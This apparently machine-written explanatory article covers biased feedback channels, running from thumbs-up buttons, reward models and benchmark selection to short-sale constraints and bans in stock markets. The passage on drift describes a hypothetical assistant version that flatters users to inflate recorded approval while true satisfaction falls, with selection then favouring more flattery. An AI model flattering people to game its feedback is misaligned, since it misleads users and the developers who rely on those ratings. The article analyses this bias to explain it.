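# One-Sided Feedback Channels and Upward Bias in AI Evaluation and Preference Data

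## What a one-sided feedback channel is

A feedback channel collects judgments about something and reports them as a single figure, such as a share price, an average rating, a test score or a count of accidents. A channel is one-sided when it records favourable judgments more easily or more often than unfavourable ones. Its figure then tends to be too favourable, even if every contributor is honest and the arithmetic is correct. Economists know the pattern from stock markets in which pessimists cannot bet against a share. It also affects the ways companies and researchers judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems: approval buttons, the training that uses them, public tests and rankings, and accident reports.

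### The approval button

Suppose 10,000 people use a chat assistant and 60% of them are satisfied with the answer they get. Under the answer are two buttons, thumb up and thumb down. Most people press neither. Of the satisfied users 2% press thumb up, and of the dissatisfied users 0.5% press thumb down. That makes 120 presses up and 20 presses down, so recorded approval is 120 out of 140, or 86%. (These are illustrative numbers, not measurements from a real product.)

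Any channel of this kind has four parts. The judgment is what each person thinks of the answer. The filter is whatever determines which judgments enter the record. Here it is the small effort of pressing a button, which dissatisfied users make a quarter as often as satisfied ones. The aggregate is the single figure calculated from the recorded judgments, here 86%. The reader is whoever or whatever acts on that figure, perhaps a product manager or a program that adjusts the assistant to raise it. The upward bias is the amount by which the aggregate exceeds, on average, the figure that a complete record would give, here 26 percentage points.

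A symmetric channel, by contrast, passes favourable and unfavourable judgments at the same rate, which can be tiny. If 0.5% of each group pressed a button, the record would hold 30 presses up and 20 down. The favourable share would still be 60%, though the estimate would be rather noisy.

The true odds that a user is satisfied are 6 to 4, or 1.5 to 1. The filter passes favourable judgments at four times the rate of unfavourable ones, so the recorded odds are four times as large, at 6 to 1, or 86% favourable. Adding users does not reduce this bias. With a million users, the channel would collect 14,000 presses and the sampling error would fall from about three percentage points to about 0.3, but the recorded share would still be 86%.

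Write p for the share of satisfied users and r for the ratio of the two pressing rates. The upward bias is then

p(1 − p)(r − 1) / (pr + 1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no judgment. It is zero when all users agree, and in that case this type of filter cannot distort the result. When r = 4, the bias is largest for a product that satisfies one user in three, which appears to satisfy two in three. More generally, for any filter that keeps some judgments and drops others, the bias in the average equals the covariance between a judgment and its chance of being recorded, divided by the average chance of being recorded. The average is therefore too high when favorable judgments are more likely to be recorded.

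### Some vocabulary from AI

In AI, the judgments often pass through one or two statistical models before they affect what a user sees, so describing the process requires a few terms.

*Preference data* are records of which AI responses people approved of or chose. Usually, a person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Preference data can also come from button presses, which are cheaper to collect.

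A *reward model* takes a request and a response and outputs a number that predicts how much people would approve of the response. Developers train it on preference data, then use it to train a second model, the one people will use, to produce responses that earn higher numbers. The second model learns from people's judgments only through the reward model. If the preference data are too favourable to some kind of response, the reward model will tend to learn that bias and pass it on to the second model.

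A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the score, usually the share of answers marked correct, to compare models.

The *Bradley–Terry model* turns wins and losses in paired comparisons into one strength score per competitor. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)) under the model. A competitor that wins three out of four comparisons against another therefore has a strength about 1.1 higher (the natural logarithm of 3). Chat-model rankings and reward models both commonly use this equation. Because strength is a logarithm of odds, a filter that is four times as likely to record one model's wins as its losses adds 1.39, the logarithm of 4, to that model's apparent strength, whoever the opponent is. With this filter, a model exactly as good as its rival would seem to win 80% of the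 time.

### Three forms and their formulas

Most judgments come in degrees, and a channel can lose the unfavorable ones in more than one way. The formulas below are for judgments that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with true mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures dispersion, which is how widely judgments or measurements of the same thing differ.

**(a) Negatives go unrecorded.** People whose judgment falls below some cut-off c stay silent. The mean of the judgments that remain is

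μ + σ · φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α)), where α = (c − μ)/σ.

Here φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, and 1 − Φ(α) is the share of the curve above it. Statisticians call φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α)) the inverse Mills ratio. If only above-average judgments enter the record, α is zero, the ratio is 0.399/0.5, and the recorded mean is too high by 0.80σ. A cut-off one standard deviation below the mean excludes only the most critical 16% of people but still raises the recorded mean by 0.29σ. A cut-off one standard deviation above the mean raises it by 1.53σ. The approval button is a milder case because it excludes only some of the negative judgments.

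**(b) Weak results are withdrawn.** Someone measures the same thing N times, or tests N versions of it, and publishes only the highest score. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection bias in randomized experiments, derives the resulting bias for N = 2. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. The two errors average zero, so the bias comes only from the distance. The difference between two independent normal errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ is normal with variance σ₁² + σ₂², and half its average absolute value is √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2π). If both standard deviations equal σ, the bias is 0.56σ. The bias grows with N, but more and more slowly. It is 1.54σ for the best of ten, about 2.0σ for the best of 27, and 2.25σ for the best of fifty.

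This upward bias does not require normally distributed scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of a public ranking of chat models, proves it for independent draws from any single distribution with a finite mean. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls at or below x, the chance that all N scores do is F(x)^N, which is smaller wherever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The best score is therefore more likely to be high than a typical score, and its average is higher as long as the scores vary at all. The shape of the distribution affects the size of the excess, but *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) derives the largest excess that independent errors can produce. For ten scores with the same standard deviation σ, that bound is 2.12σ, compared with 1.54σ for normal errors.

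This form has several names, most commonly the *winner's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value. In their simplest example, three projects are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the manager should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

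That example is a worst case in that the three projects are equally good. When true values differ, the best option tends to win on merit and luck matters less. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their own paper, recalculated how fast the effect fades. The expected disappointment is 0.54 when true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and zero, so the effect fades more slowly than they first reported. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) splits the excess into steps for models whose scores accumulate over many test items. Each step contributes the amount by which the next round of noise raises the expected top score, which is large while the models are close together and nearly zero once one of them is far ahead.

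**(c) Losses count as zero.** Every result enters the record, but each loss is entered as zero. Examples are a bonus scheme that pays a trader a share of each year's profit and charges nothing for a loss, and an exam that scores a wrong answer the same as a blank. If the true result X is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of max(X, 0) is 0.40σ. For a general mean μ, the average is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). Subtracting μ gives the upward bias, which equals the average loss the rule erases. The bias is smaller when the mean is well above zero, because losses are rarer. At μ = σ it is only 0.08σ.

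The constants all follow from the average distance of a normal quantity from its mean, which is 0.80σ. Form (a), with its cut-off at the mean, keeps only the upper half of the curve, so it adds the full 0.80σ. Form (c) also keeps the upper half but counts the lower half as zeros in the average, which halves the figure to 0.40σ. Taking the best of two draws adds half the average gap between them. The difference between two draws has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, so the average gap is 0.80 × √2 · σ, and half of that is 0.56σ.

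| Form | Upward bias | σ = 1 point | σ = 5 points | σ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Only above-average judgments recorded | 0.80σ | 0.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| (b) Best of 2 published | 0.56σ | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| (b) Best of 10 published | 1.54σ | 1.5 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| (b) Best of 27 published | about 2.0σ | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| (c) Losses count as zero, true mean zero | 0.40σ | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

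All three biases grow with dispersion, and in the cases in the table they are proportional to it. If people come to disagree twice as much, the bias doubles even if the filter stays the same. Controversial or hard-to-measure things will therefore look better, relative to their true value, than things everyone agrees on.

The σ in these formulas can stand for different things. In form (a) it is usually real disagreement among people, which more data will not reduce. In form (b) it is often measurement error, which more test questions do reduce. Viakhirev and colleagues illustrated the second case using one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in eight configurations that differed in prompting and in how much randomness they allowed in the answers. They simulated choosing the best configuration on a budget of 64 test items from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. When each configuration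 answered eight items of its own, the winner's score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 18.9 percentage points on average. When all eight answered the same 64 items, the excess was 3.1 points. The standard deviation of one configuration's score works out to about 17 points in the first design and 6 in the second, which accounts for much of the gap. The rest arises because the configurations in the second design share questions, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores together and has little effect on which one wins.

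### Neighbouring problems

Random noise is the easiest to distinguish from a one-sided channel. If people sometimes press the wrong button, or forget to press for reasons unrelated to their opinion, the record becomes less precise but doesn't keep one side's judgments more often than the other's. Wrong presses that are equally common in both directions pull the average towards the middle. Forms (b) and (c) can, however, turn noise into bias. For example, the average of ten noisy scores is unbiased, but publishing only the highest score introduces a bias.

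A second problem that resembles a one-sided channel is raters sincerely preferring the wrong thing. If most users prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and every user votes, the score will be a poor guide to accuracy. But the channel has lost no feedback, so the upward bias as defined above is zero. Collecting votes from the silent users would completely fix the button example, but it wouldn't help here because everyone has already voted and would vote the same way again. The two problems can occur together, and a high approval figure alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

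Extremity bias arises when people report only strong opinions, favourable or unfavourable. Whether it makes a channel one-sided depends on the population that uses the channel. If delighted and furious users are equally common, and the mild opinions also balance, the recorded average is accurate and only the spread is exaggerated. But strong opinions may be unevenly split. For example, a product might delight 20% of its users (a score of +2), mildly disappoint 70% (−1) and infuriate 10% (−2). The true average is −0.5, but if only the delighted and the furious leave reviews, the recorded average is +0.67. The channel then records every favourable judgment but only one in eight unfavourable ones, even though it filters both by the same rule.

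### Channels that push downward

A one-sided channel can also bias an estimate downward. A telephone line that accepts only complaints is form (a) with the sign reversed. If the callers were the less satisfied half of customers, using their average satisfaction as the average for all customers would give an estimate that is too low by the same 0.80σ. Few people make that error with a complaint line, since its purpose is clear from its name.

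Research on learning describes a subtler case of downward bias. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People and organisations repeat what went well and drop what went badly. When they overestimate an option, they try it again and find out, but an underestimate persists because they avoid the option. Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies this to first impressions. A bad impression reduces further contact, so it is more stable than a good one.

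*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect appears even if the learner keeps sampling after bad results, but less. In its example, a learner samples an option with a true mean of zero twice, then takes ten more samples if the first average was positive and only one more if it was negative. If the first two results average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later samples dilute the bad ones less, so the expected final average across all starts is −0.141σ. This bias is also proportional to the standard deviation, σ.

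The sign of the bias depends on which first results lead the learner to sample more. Denrell proves that the average is too high whenever a worse first result leads to a larger second sample. If the numbers above were swapped, so that the learner took ten more samples after a bad start and one after a good start, the bias would be +0.141σ. A team that accepts a pleasing test result at once but reruns a disappointing one follows this second policy, even if it averages every result. The bias fades as samples accumulate. A learner who starts from a correct prior and updates by Bayes's rule avoids it on average. However, under the original policy, which samples more after a good start, most such learners still end below the prior mean if the distributions are normal, while a minority end well above it.

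The effect also occurs in groups. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective hot stove effect, in which groups correct overestimates of an option's value more readily than underestimates. On a review site, buyers avoid products with poor ratings, and people who don't buy don't review, so an undeservedly low early rating can persist. We therefore can't assume that ratings run high. Satisfied customers may also review more readily than dissatisfied ones, which would raise ratings, and finding out which effect is larger on a given site requires measurement.

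In computer science, Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) studied a cleaner version of the problem in *Apple tasting*, where a learner sees outcomes only for the items it accepts. The name suggests an inspector who must bite into an apple to learn whether it is sound. *Apple Tasting* (2023) gives the standard formulation, in which the learner labels each item 1 or 0 and sees the true label only after answering 1. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a variant in which the learner also chooses which item to judge next, and its history shows a blank symbol wherever it answered 0.

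A bank that lends only to applicants it trusts gets one-sided feedback. If it accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants, 450 of whom repay, and refuses the other 500, 300 of whom would have repaid, it can check only the loans it made, and it was right about 90% of those. Over all 1,000 decisions it was right 65% of the time, since only 200 refusals were correct. The missing outcomes make the refused applicants look worse than they are and the bank's judgment look better. The same missing data can therefore bias one aggregate down and another up, so the direction of a channel's bias depends on what its aggregate is supposed to measure.

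*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) gives an example from machine learning, in which a classifier predicts whether a rule of thumb disagrees with an expert. If the system checked the expert's answer only when the classifier predicted disagreement, wrong predictions of agreement would go undetected, and the system would credit the rule of thumb with successes that nobody had checked. The paper's remedy, borrowed from the apple-tasting research, is to also check a random sample of the cases in which the classifier predicted agreement.

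### Bias and drift

The bias in the button example is static. If neither the assistant nor its users change, the figure will stay at 86%, which is 26 points too high. A reader who compares one month with another will correctly see no change.

Drift is a bias that grows because someone repeatedly selects or trains a system on the biased aggregate. A feedback loop alone is not enough to cause it. As long as satisfied users of every version give feedback at a rate of 2% and dissatisfied users at 0.5%, a version that satisfies more people also gets higher recorded approval. A team that always picks the version with the highest recorded approval therefore picks the best one, even though the approval figures are inflated.

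Comparisons between versions become unreliable when the versions differ in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback. Suppose a new version flatters its users. It satisfies only 55% of them but prompts 4% of those satisfied users to press thumbs up, while 0.5% of the dissatisfied users still press thumbs down. Its recorded approval is 91%, so the team adopts it. Recorded approval rises by five points, true satisfaction falls by five, and the bias grows from 26 points to 36. If the next round of candidates includes a version that flatters more, the same comparison will favour that one too.

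## Short-sale constraints: when pessimists cannot trade

In a stock market, people express their judgments by trading, and the price aggregates them. Anyone with money who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, and an owner who thinks it is too expensive can sell. A pessimist who owns no shares has to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and later buying one back to return to the lender. If the pessimist sells at 100 and buys back at 80, the profit is 20, less the lender's fee. If the price has risen to 250 instead, the loss is 150. The potential loss is unlimited because a share price can rise without limit.

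Fees and the risk of large losses deter many investors from selling short. Most mutual funds do not sell short, according to research cited in *The Double-Edged Sword of Short-Selling Bans* (Della Corte, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026). Regulators also sometimes ban the practice, usually when prices are falling. Economists call these obstacles short-sale constraints.

### Miller's argument

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), Edward Miller explained how short-sale constraints affect prices. He assumed that investors disagree about what a share is worth. Each buys only a limited amount, because money is finite and putting all of it into one company is risky. A pessimist who cannot sell short can only stay out of the market, which has the same effect whether they think the share is slightly overpriced or worthless. Since every share must have an owner, the shares end up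 with the investors who value them most, and the price settles at the lowest valuation among those investors. Bart and Masse (1981), in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, write that the price reflects the expectations of "only the most optimistic minority".

Suppose there are 1,000 investors and 200 shares, and each investor can hold one share. Their valuations run evenly from 80 to 120, with an average of 100. The 200 shares go to the top fifth of investors, whose valuations start at 112, so the price is 112. If the valuations run from 60 to 140 instead, the average is still 100, but the top fifth starts at 124, so the price rises to 124.

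Now suppose each pessimist can short one share. Each short sale adds one share that somebody must own, so buyers must outnumber short sellers by 200, which means 600 buyers and 400 short sellers. The price is the valuation 40% of the way up the range, which is 96 in the first case and 92 in the second.

| Valuations | Average valuation | Price without shorting | Price with shorting | Upward bias |
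|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 100 | 112 | 96 | 16 |
| 60 to 140 | 100 | 124 | 92 | 32 |

If valuations run from m − k to m + k and there are s shares per investor, the price is m + k(1 − 2s) without shorting and m − ks with shorting. The upward bias is the difference, k(1 − s), so it doubles when the spread of opinion doubles.

The formula also shows how much the result depends on a small group being able to hold the whole supply. With 700 shares and valuations from 80 to 120, the price without shorting is 92, which is below the average valuation but still above the price with shorting, 86.

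The limit of one share each is crude, since people buy more of what they think is a bargain. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, a survey of this literature, give a version in which each investor's demand is proportional to the gap between the investor's own estimate and the price. Let d be the discount below the average estimate at which investors would hold the whole supply if everyone could trade freely. It is larger when investors dislike risk more, when the share is riskier, and when there are more shares to hold. With estimates spread evenly from m − k to m + k and no shorting, the price is

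m − d if k is less than d, and m + k − 2√(kd) otherwise.

The price with free shorting is m − d throughout. Subtracting it from the second expression gives an upward bias of (√k − √d)². If d is 4, the bias is zero when k is 4, one when k is 9, four when k is 16 and sixteen when k is 36.

When disagreement is below the threshold, even the most pessimistic investor wants to own some shares at the going price, so nobody wants to sell short and a ban has no effect. Above the threshold, the bias grows more than proportionally with disagreement. A ban should therefore matter only for shares that investors disagree strongly about.

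Both versions assume that investors keep their own estimates without adjusting for the pessimists who are missing from the market. Diamond and Verrecchia disputed this assumption in 1987.

### Paying for the chance to resell

In Miller's model, nobody pays more than they think the share is worth. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that investors may pay more when they can resell the share later. They call investors speculative if the right to resell a stock makes them willing to pay more than if they had to keep it forever.

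In their example, a stock pays a dividend of either zero or one each period, and a payment one period away is worth three quarters of a payment now. Two groups of investors can each afford to buy all the stock, and neither can sell short. Both groups see the same dividends but draw different conclusions from them. After a period without a dividend, group 1 puts the chance of one next period at 1/2, and group 2 puts it at 1/3. After a dividend, group 1 puts the chance of another at 1/3, and group 2 puts it at 3/4.

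| Last dividend | Value to group 1 if held forever | Value to group 2 if held forever | Market price | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 | Group 1 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 | Group 2 |

If group 2 had to hold the stock permanently, it would value it at 1.45 after a zero and 1.91 after a dividend, more than group 1 would in either situation. At those prices, group 1 expects to profit by buying after a zero, waiting for a dividend, and selling to group 2 for 1.91. By group 1's own odds this plan is worth 1.75, so competition among its members pushes the price after a zero up to at least 1.75. Group 2 can now expect to sell at 1.75 when the dividends stop, which raises the stock's value to group 2 after a dividend from 1.91 to 2.03. That makes group 1's plan more valuable still, and each increase leads to another, smaller one until the prices converge to 24/13 after a zero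 and 27/13 after a dividend (the paper gives the second as 2.04 in decimals, a slip for 2.08).

These prices are 27% and 9% above the highest value anyone in the market would put on the dividends alone. In Miller's model the price cannot exceed the most optimistic investor's estimate, but with resale it can. The result needs two strong assumptions, that the two groups never learn from the dividends they see and that they agree exactly on the price in every future situation. Harrison and Kreps themselves call the second assumption "heroic".

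Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, attribute continued disagreement among people with the same information to overconfidence. In their model, two groups watch the same sources of information, but each places too much trust in a different one. As news arrives, which group is more optimistic changes. A share therefore comes with an option to sell it to the other group whenever that group becomes more optimistic. When the owner uses the option, the proceeds include the difference between the two valuations and the value of the buyer's option to resell later.

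Without trading costs, it is profitable for an owner to sell as soon as the other group's valuation exceeds their own. The gain from each sale is tiny, but the two groups' valuations cross so often that the option to resell is worth a lot. The model therefore predicts that bubbles and heavy trading occur together. The survey by Scheinkman and Xiong cites a suggestive case from the late 1990s, when internet stocks made up 6% of the value of the US stock market and 20% of its trading volume. This fits the prediction, but other theories of bubbles are also consistent with heavy trading.

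### Hidden bad news and crashes

In *Differences of Opinion, Short-Sales Constraints, and Market Crashes* (2003), Hong and Stein studied what happens to information that pessimists do not reveal. Suppose one group of investors thinks a share is worth 100 and a second group, based on its own research, thinks it is worth 70. The second group cannot sell short, so it stays out. Other traders can tell that its estimate is below the market price but not how far below.

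Then the first group receives mildly bad news and will pay only 95. If the second group's estimate had been 94, its members would start buying after a small further fall, and the decline would stop there. Instead no buyers appear at 94, or at 90, or at 80. At each step the market learns that the second group's opinion is worse than it had supposed, and the price falls much further than the first group's news could justify. (The numbers are illustrative.)

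Hong and Stein also include rational traders who can sell short and who allow for what the silent group might know, so the price in their model is not too high on average. Because of the constraint, bad news builds up and then enters the price all at once, while good news enters as it arrives.

The evidence on crashes is divided. Della Corte and colleagues cite Deng, Gao and Kim (2020), who used a US regulatory experiment and found that removing short-sale constraints reduced crash risk in individual stocks. This agrees with Hong and Stein. But Della Corte and colleagues also cite Bris, Goetzmann and Zhu (2007), who found that market returns are less prone to extreme falls in countries that restrict shorting.

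### Do disagreement and constraints predict low returns?

Nobody can observe overpricing directly, because nobody knows the correct price. But an overpriced share should earn lower returns later, as the facts come out and disappoint the optimists.

Diether, Malloy and Scherbina looked for such low returns in *Differences of Opinion and the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (2002). Each month they sorted US stocks into five groups by the dispersion of analysts' earnings forecasts, measured as the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by the absolute value of their mean. Between 1983 and 2000, the group with the most dispersion earned 9.48 percentage points a year less than the group with the least. The difference was largest among small companies and among stocks that had done badly over the previous year. They took the result as support for Miller, because investors should have demanded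 higher returns if disagreement were simply a kind of risk.

They also pointed out that analysts can produce the same bias even when nothing restricts short selling. An analyst whose employer wants a company's business, or who relies on the company's managers for information, has a reason to keep a poor outlook private. Suppose five analysts expect earnings per share of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. If the analyst with the lowest forecast stays silent, the published average is 5.75. If opinions are twice as spread out, at −1, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the true average is still 5 but the published average is 6.5. An investor who treats the published average as the true one will pay too much, and more so when analysts disagree more. The missing forecast also makes analysts appear to agree more than they do. In the first case, the published forecasts run from 4 to 8, while the full set runs from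 2 to 8. Researchers who measure disagreement with published forecasts are therefore also using one-sided data.

Miller's argument requires both disagreement and a constraint, but many early tests looked at only one of them. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu tested the two together in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* (2006). They found significant overvaluation among stocks with both high disagreement and tight constraints, and no systematic overvaluation where either was missing. This is the most specific evidence for Miller among the studies of stock returns, because a theory based on disagreement alone, or on shorting costs alone, would not predict it. Consistent with this, Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet (2025), whom Della Corte and colleagues also cite, found that many apparent profit opportunities in stock prices disappear after subtracting the cost of shorting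 each stock.

Fellner and Theissen, in *Short Sale Constraints, Divergence of Opinion and Asset Prices* (2014), ran laboratory markets in which they controlled both whether short selling was allowed and how far participants' opinions diverged. Prices were higher without short selling, as Miller predicted. Greater divergence did not raise them further, although he predicted that it would.

Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, reject Miller's argument more completely. Analysts' forecasts can differ because analysts disagree, or because the company's future is so uncertain that any forecast is likely to be far off. The usual measure, the dispersion of forecasts, mixes the two. Doukas and colleagues used a measure of diversity of opinion designed to exclude the uncertainty, and found that stocks with more diverse opinions went on to earn higher returns,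 the opposite of what Miller's argument implies. Their dispute with Diether and colleagues is therefore partly about whether the dispersion of forecasts measures disagreement.

There is also a way to get low returns from disagreement without any short-sale constraint. Goulding, Santosh and Zhang (2025), in *Disagreement, Skewness, and Asset Prices*, start from the fact that most shares have positively skewed returns, with a small chance of a very large gain. An optimist who buys such a share might receive that gain, while a pessimist who shorts it might have to pay it. So even if the two are equally far from the average opinion, the optimist wants to buy more shares than the pessimist wants to short. At a price equal to the average opinion there would be more buying than selling, and the price has to rise. In their model the effect of disagreement on expected return is proportional to

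−volatility × skewness × variance of beliefs.

For assets with negative skewness, the sign reverses. That would account for earlier findings that disagreement goes with higher returns on corporate bonds and mortgage securities, which Miller's argument does not explain. In US stocks, a portfolio built to isolate the interaction of skewness and disagreement returned −6.4% a year in excess of the risk-free rate. The interaction remained after Goulding and colleagues removed the stocks that were most expensive to short.

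They regard the two explanations as compatible, since a short-sale constraint is another reason why pessimists trade less than optimists. But their result means that Diether and colleagues' finding of low returns on stocks that analysts disagree about is not enough to show that short-sale constraints caused those returns. Boehme and colleagues' finding is harder to explain by skewness alone, unless the stocks that are hard to short are also the most skewed.

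### What happened when regulators banned shorting

A ban changes the constraint abruptly, while opinions about the companies may stay much as they were. If Miller is right, prices should rise.

On 18 September 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission banned most short sales in 797 financial stocks. The ban lasted until 8 October, and stock exchanges added more companies during that time. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, matched 727 banned stocks with unbanned stocks on the same exchange that had similar market value and trading volume. Short selling in the largest banned stocks fell by about 77%, so the ban did keep many pessimists from shorting.

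In a 2010 draft, Boehmer and colleagues reported that the banned stocks rose sharply. But the government announced its plan to rescue the banks on the same day as the ban, and either announcement could have caused the rise. The companies that the exchanges added later provide a cleaner test because their additions did not coincide with the rescue news. Those stocks did not rise when they joined the list, and they underperformed while the ban lasted. Investors may have taken a place on the list as a sign that a company was in trouble, but the result is still evidence against a large artificial boost to prices.

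Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, estimated the effects of the 2007–09 bans by using differences in when countries imposed and lifted them and in which stocks they covered. Across thirty countries, they found that the bans failed to support prices, except possibly for US financial stocks, where the effect of the ban is hard to separate from that of the bank rescue. The bans slowed the rate at which prices absorbed information, especially in falling markets. They also made trading more expensive by widening the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which one can buy a share and the price at which one can sell it.

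In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned short selling for two months, while other European countries did not. Della Corte and colleagues compared 1,922 stocks in 17 markets over the month before and the month after the bans began. In the month after, stocks gained an average of 0.61% a day in countries with bans and 0.65% a day in those without, so the bans did not visibly support average prices. Bid-ask spreads widened by about 0.12 percentage points more in countries with bans.

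The bans did reduce one measure of extreme losses. Maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low, was 3.1 percentage points smaller for stocks under a ban. The reduction was larger for stocks in which professional institutions owned a smaller share. Della Corte and colleagues explain this with a model in which well-informed owners can still sell during a ban. When there are few such owners, a ban removes much of the selling that could drive the price very low in the short run. The model covers only the period before the truth about a company comes out, so it doesn't address whether the missing falls come later, as Hong and Stein would predict. The results do show that suppressing negative judgments can hide the worst readings without raising the average.

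The studies of bans are strong evidence against the claim that short-sale constraints always inflate prices. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that constraints inflate prices when disagreement is large. The headline estimates average over all banned stocks, including many that hardly anyone wanted to short, and the threshold model predicts no effect for those stocks. The bans also made shares more expensive to trade, which makes them less attractive to own and could offset part of any price increase. Neither point explains why the stocks added to the US list did so badly.

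South Korea provides a longer and more recent case. The government banned short selling in all stocks from 6 November 2023, and that day the main Kospi index rose 5.66% and the secondary Kosdaq index rose 7.34%. In *South Korea’s stock market soars as short selling ban takes effect*, Song (2023) attributed the rise to an expectation that short sellers would buy back the shares they owed. Such purchases happen once, whereas the bias in Miller's model should last as long as the ban. Heavily shorted stocks should have gained the most, but two weeks later they showed no clear direction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *5 of Top 10 KOSPI Stocks Show Lower Gains Than KOSPI*.

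Short selling returned in full on 31 March 2025, as the country's regulator, the Financial Services Commission, had announced a week earlier in *Stock Short Selling to be Fully Reinstated from March 31* (2025). The Kospi and Kosdaq both fell about 3% that day. The newsletter Blue Roof Politics reported in *Short Selling Returns to a Battered Stock Market* that battery makers, on which short sellers had concentrated, fell further, with Ecopro down 12.59%. According to the Asia Business Daily, both indices had recovered by 2 May, despite new tariffs announced by the United States in the meantime. The Kospi was at 2,560, compared with 2,558 on the last trading day of the ban, and the Kosdaq was up 4%.

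*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) records that the Kospi went on to gain 76% over 2025 as a whole. Many factors move an index, so this gain cannot be attributed to the return of short sellers, nor can the index show the effect of the ban. The ban covered every stock, which left no exempt Korean companies for comparison. The Korea Capital Market Institute did compare groups of stocks for an earlier full ban, over the 120 days before and after it began. The Asia Business Daily reports that the institute found prices became less efficient, meaning that they reflected available information less well, and that extreme gains became more frequent.

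### From prices to ratings

A dissatisfied user who leaves no rating is in much the same position as an investor who cannot sell short. Whether the user is mildly disappointed or furious, the aggregate does not change. Boehme and colleagues found that overvaluation requires both disagreement and a short-sale constraint. The formula for the approval button is an exact parallel, since the bias is zero if everyone agrees or if both sides press at the same rate.

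However, a market limits the bias in some ways that ratings do not. In the example with 1,000 investors, the ten most enthusiastic cannot set the price alone, because all 200 shares must be sold. If the company issued another 200 shares, the price would fall from 112 to 104. An average rating can come from any number of raters, and there are no shares to sell that would bring it down. If only the ten most enthusiastic investors posted their valuations, the average would be 119.8.

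The resale models do not apply to ratings, because a rater has nothing to sell to a more enthusiastic rater, and an average rating cannot exceed the highest rating given. Hong and Stein's argument applies better. If dissatisfied users stay silent until some event prompts them to speak, a product's rating could drop suddenly without any change in the product.

The larger difference is that people can profit from correcting a share price but not from correcting a rating. When a share is too expensive, anyone who can short it makes money by pushing the price down, and existing owners gain by selling before others do. The company's profits eventually show who was right. Someone who knows that a rating of 4.8 should be 4.0 earns nothing by adding a low score, which will barely move an average of thousands of scores. (Schemes that let people bet against a claim are meant to supply the missing reward.)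 The weak effect of shorting bans on average share prices is therefore little reassurance about ratings, because even during a ban, owners can still sell and professionals are still paid to notice when a price is wrong.

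## Whether readers can correct for missing bad news

A short-sale ban is public, so an investor who sees little selling can estimate how much more there would have been without the ban and value the share accordingly. If everyone does this, one-sided trading need not make prices too high on average.

Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, explain this objection with a referendum. Suppose opponents of a motion may abstain but not vote no, and the motion still passes if yes votes outnumber no votes. The result favours the yes side, but requiring a fixed number of yes votes instead could remove the bias. Miller's argument is equivalent to keeping the old rule after short-selling is banned. Diamond and Verrecchia argue that traders who know about the ban would interpret trades differently.

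### Allowing for the missing sales

In their model, a share will be worth either 1 or 0, with equal chances. Some traders already know which. The others don't, and trade for personal reasons, such as needing cash. A dealer quotes prices for buying and selling but cannot tell the two kinds of trader apart. Competition between dealers removes any expected profit, so each price equals the share's expected value given the current order and everything that happened before it.

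In their numerical example, somebody wants to trade in half of all periods, half of traders are informed, and half already own the share. In the first case, anyone can sell short. If the share is good (worth 1), the chance of a purchase in any period is 3/8, because informed traders buy and so do some uninformed ones. If it is bad (worth 0), only uninformed traders buy, and the chance is 1/8. A purchase is three times as likely for a good share, so the dealer charges 0.75. By the same reasoning, the dealer pays a seller 0.25. A period without trade is equally likely in both cases, so it leaves the expected value at 0.50.

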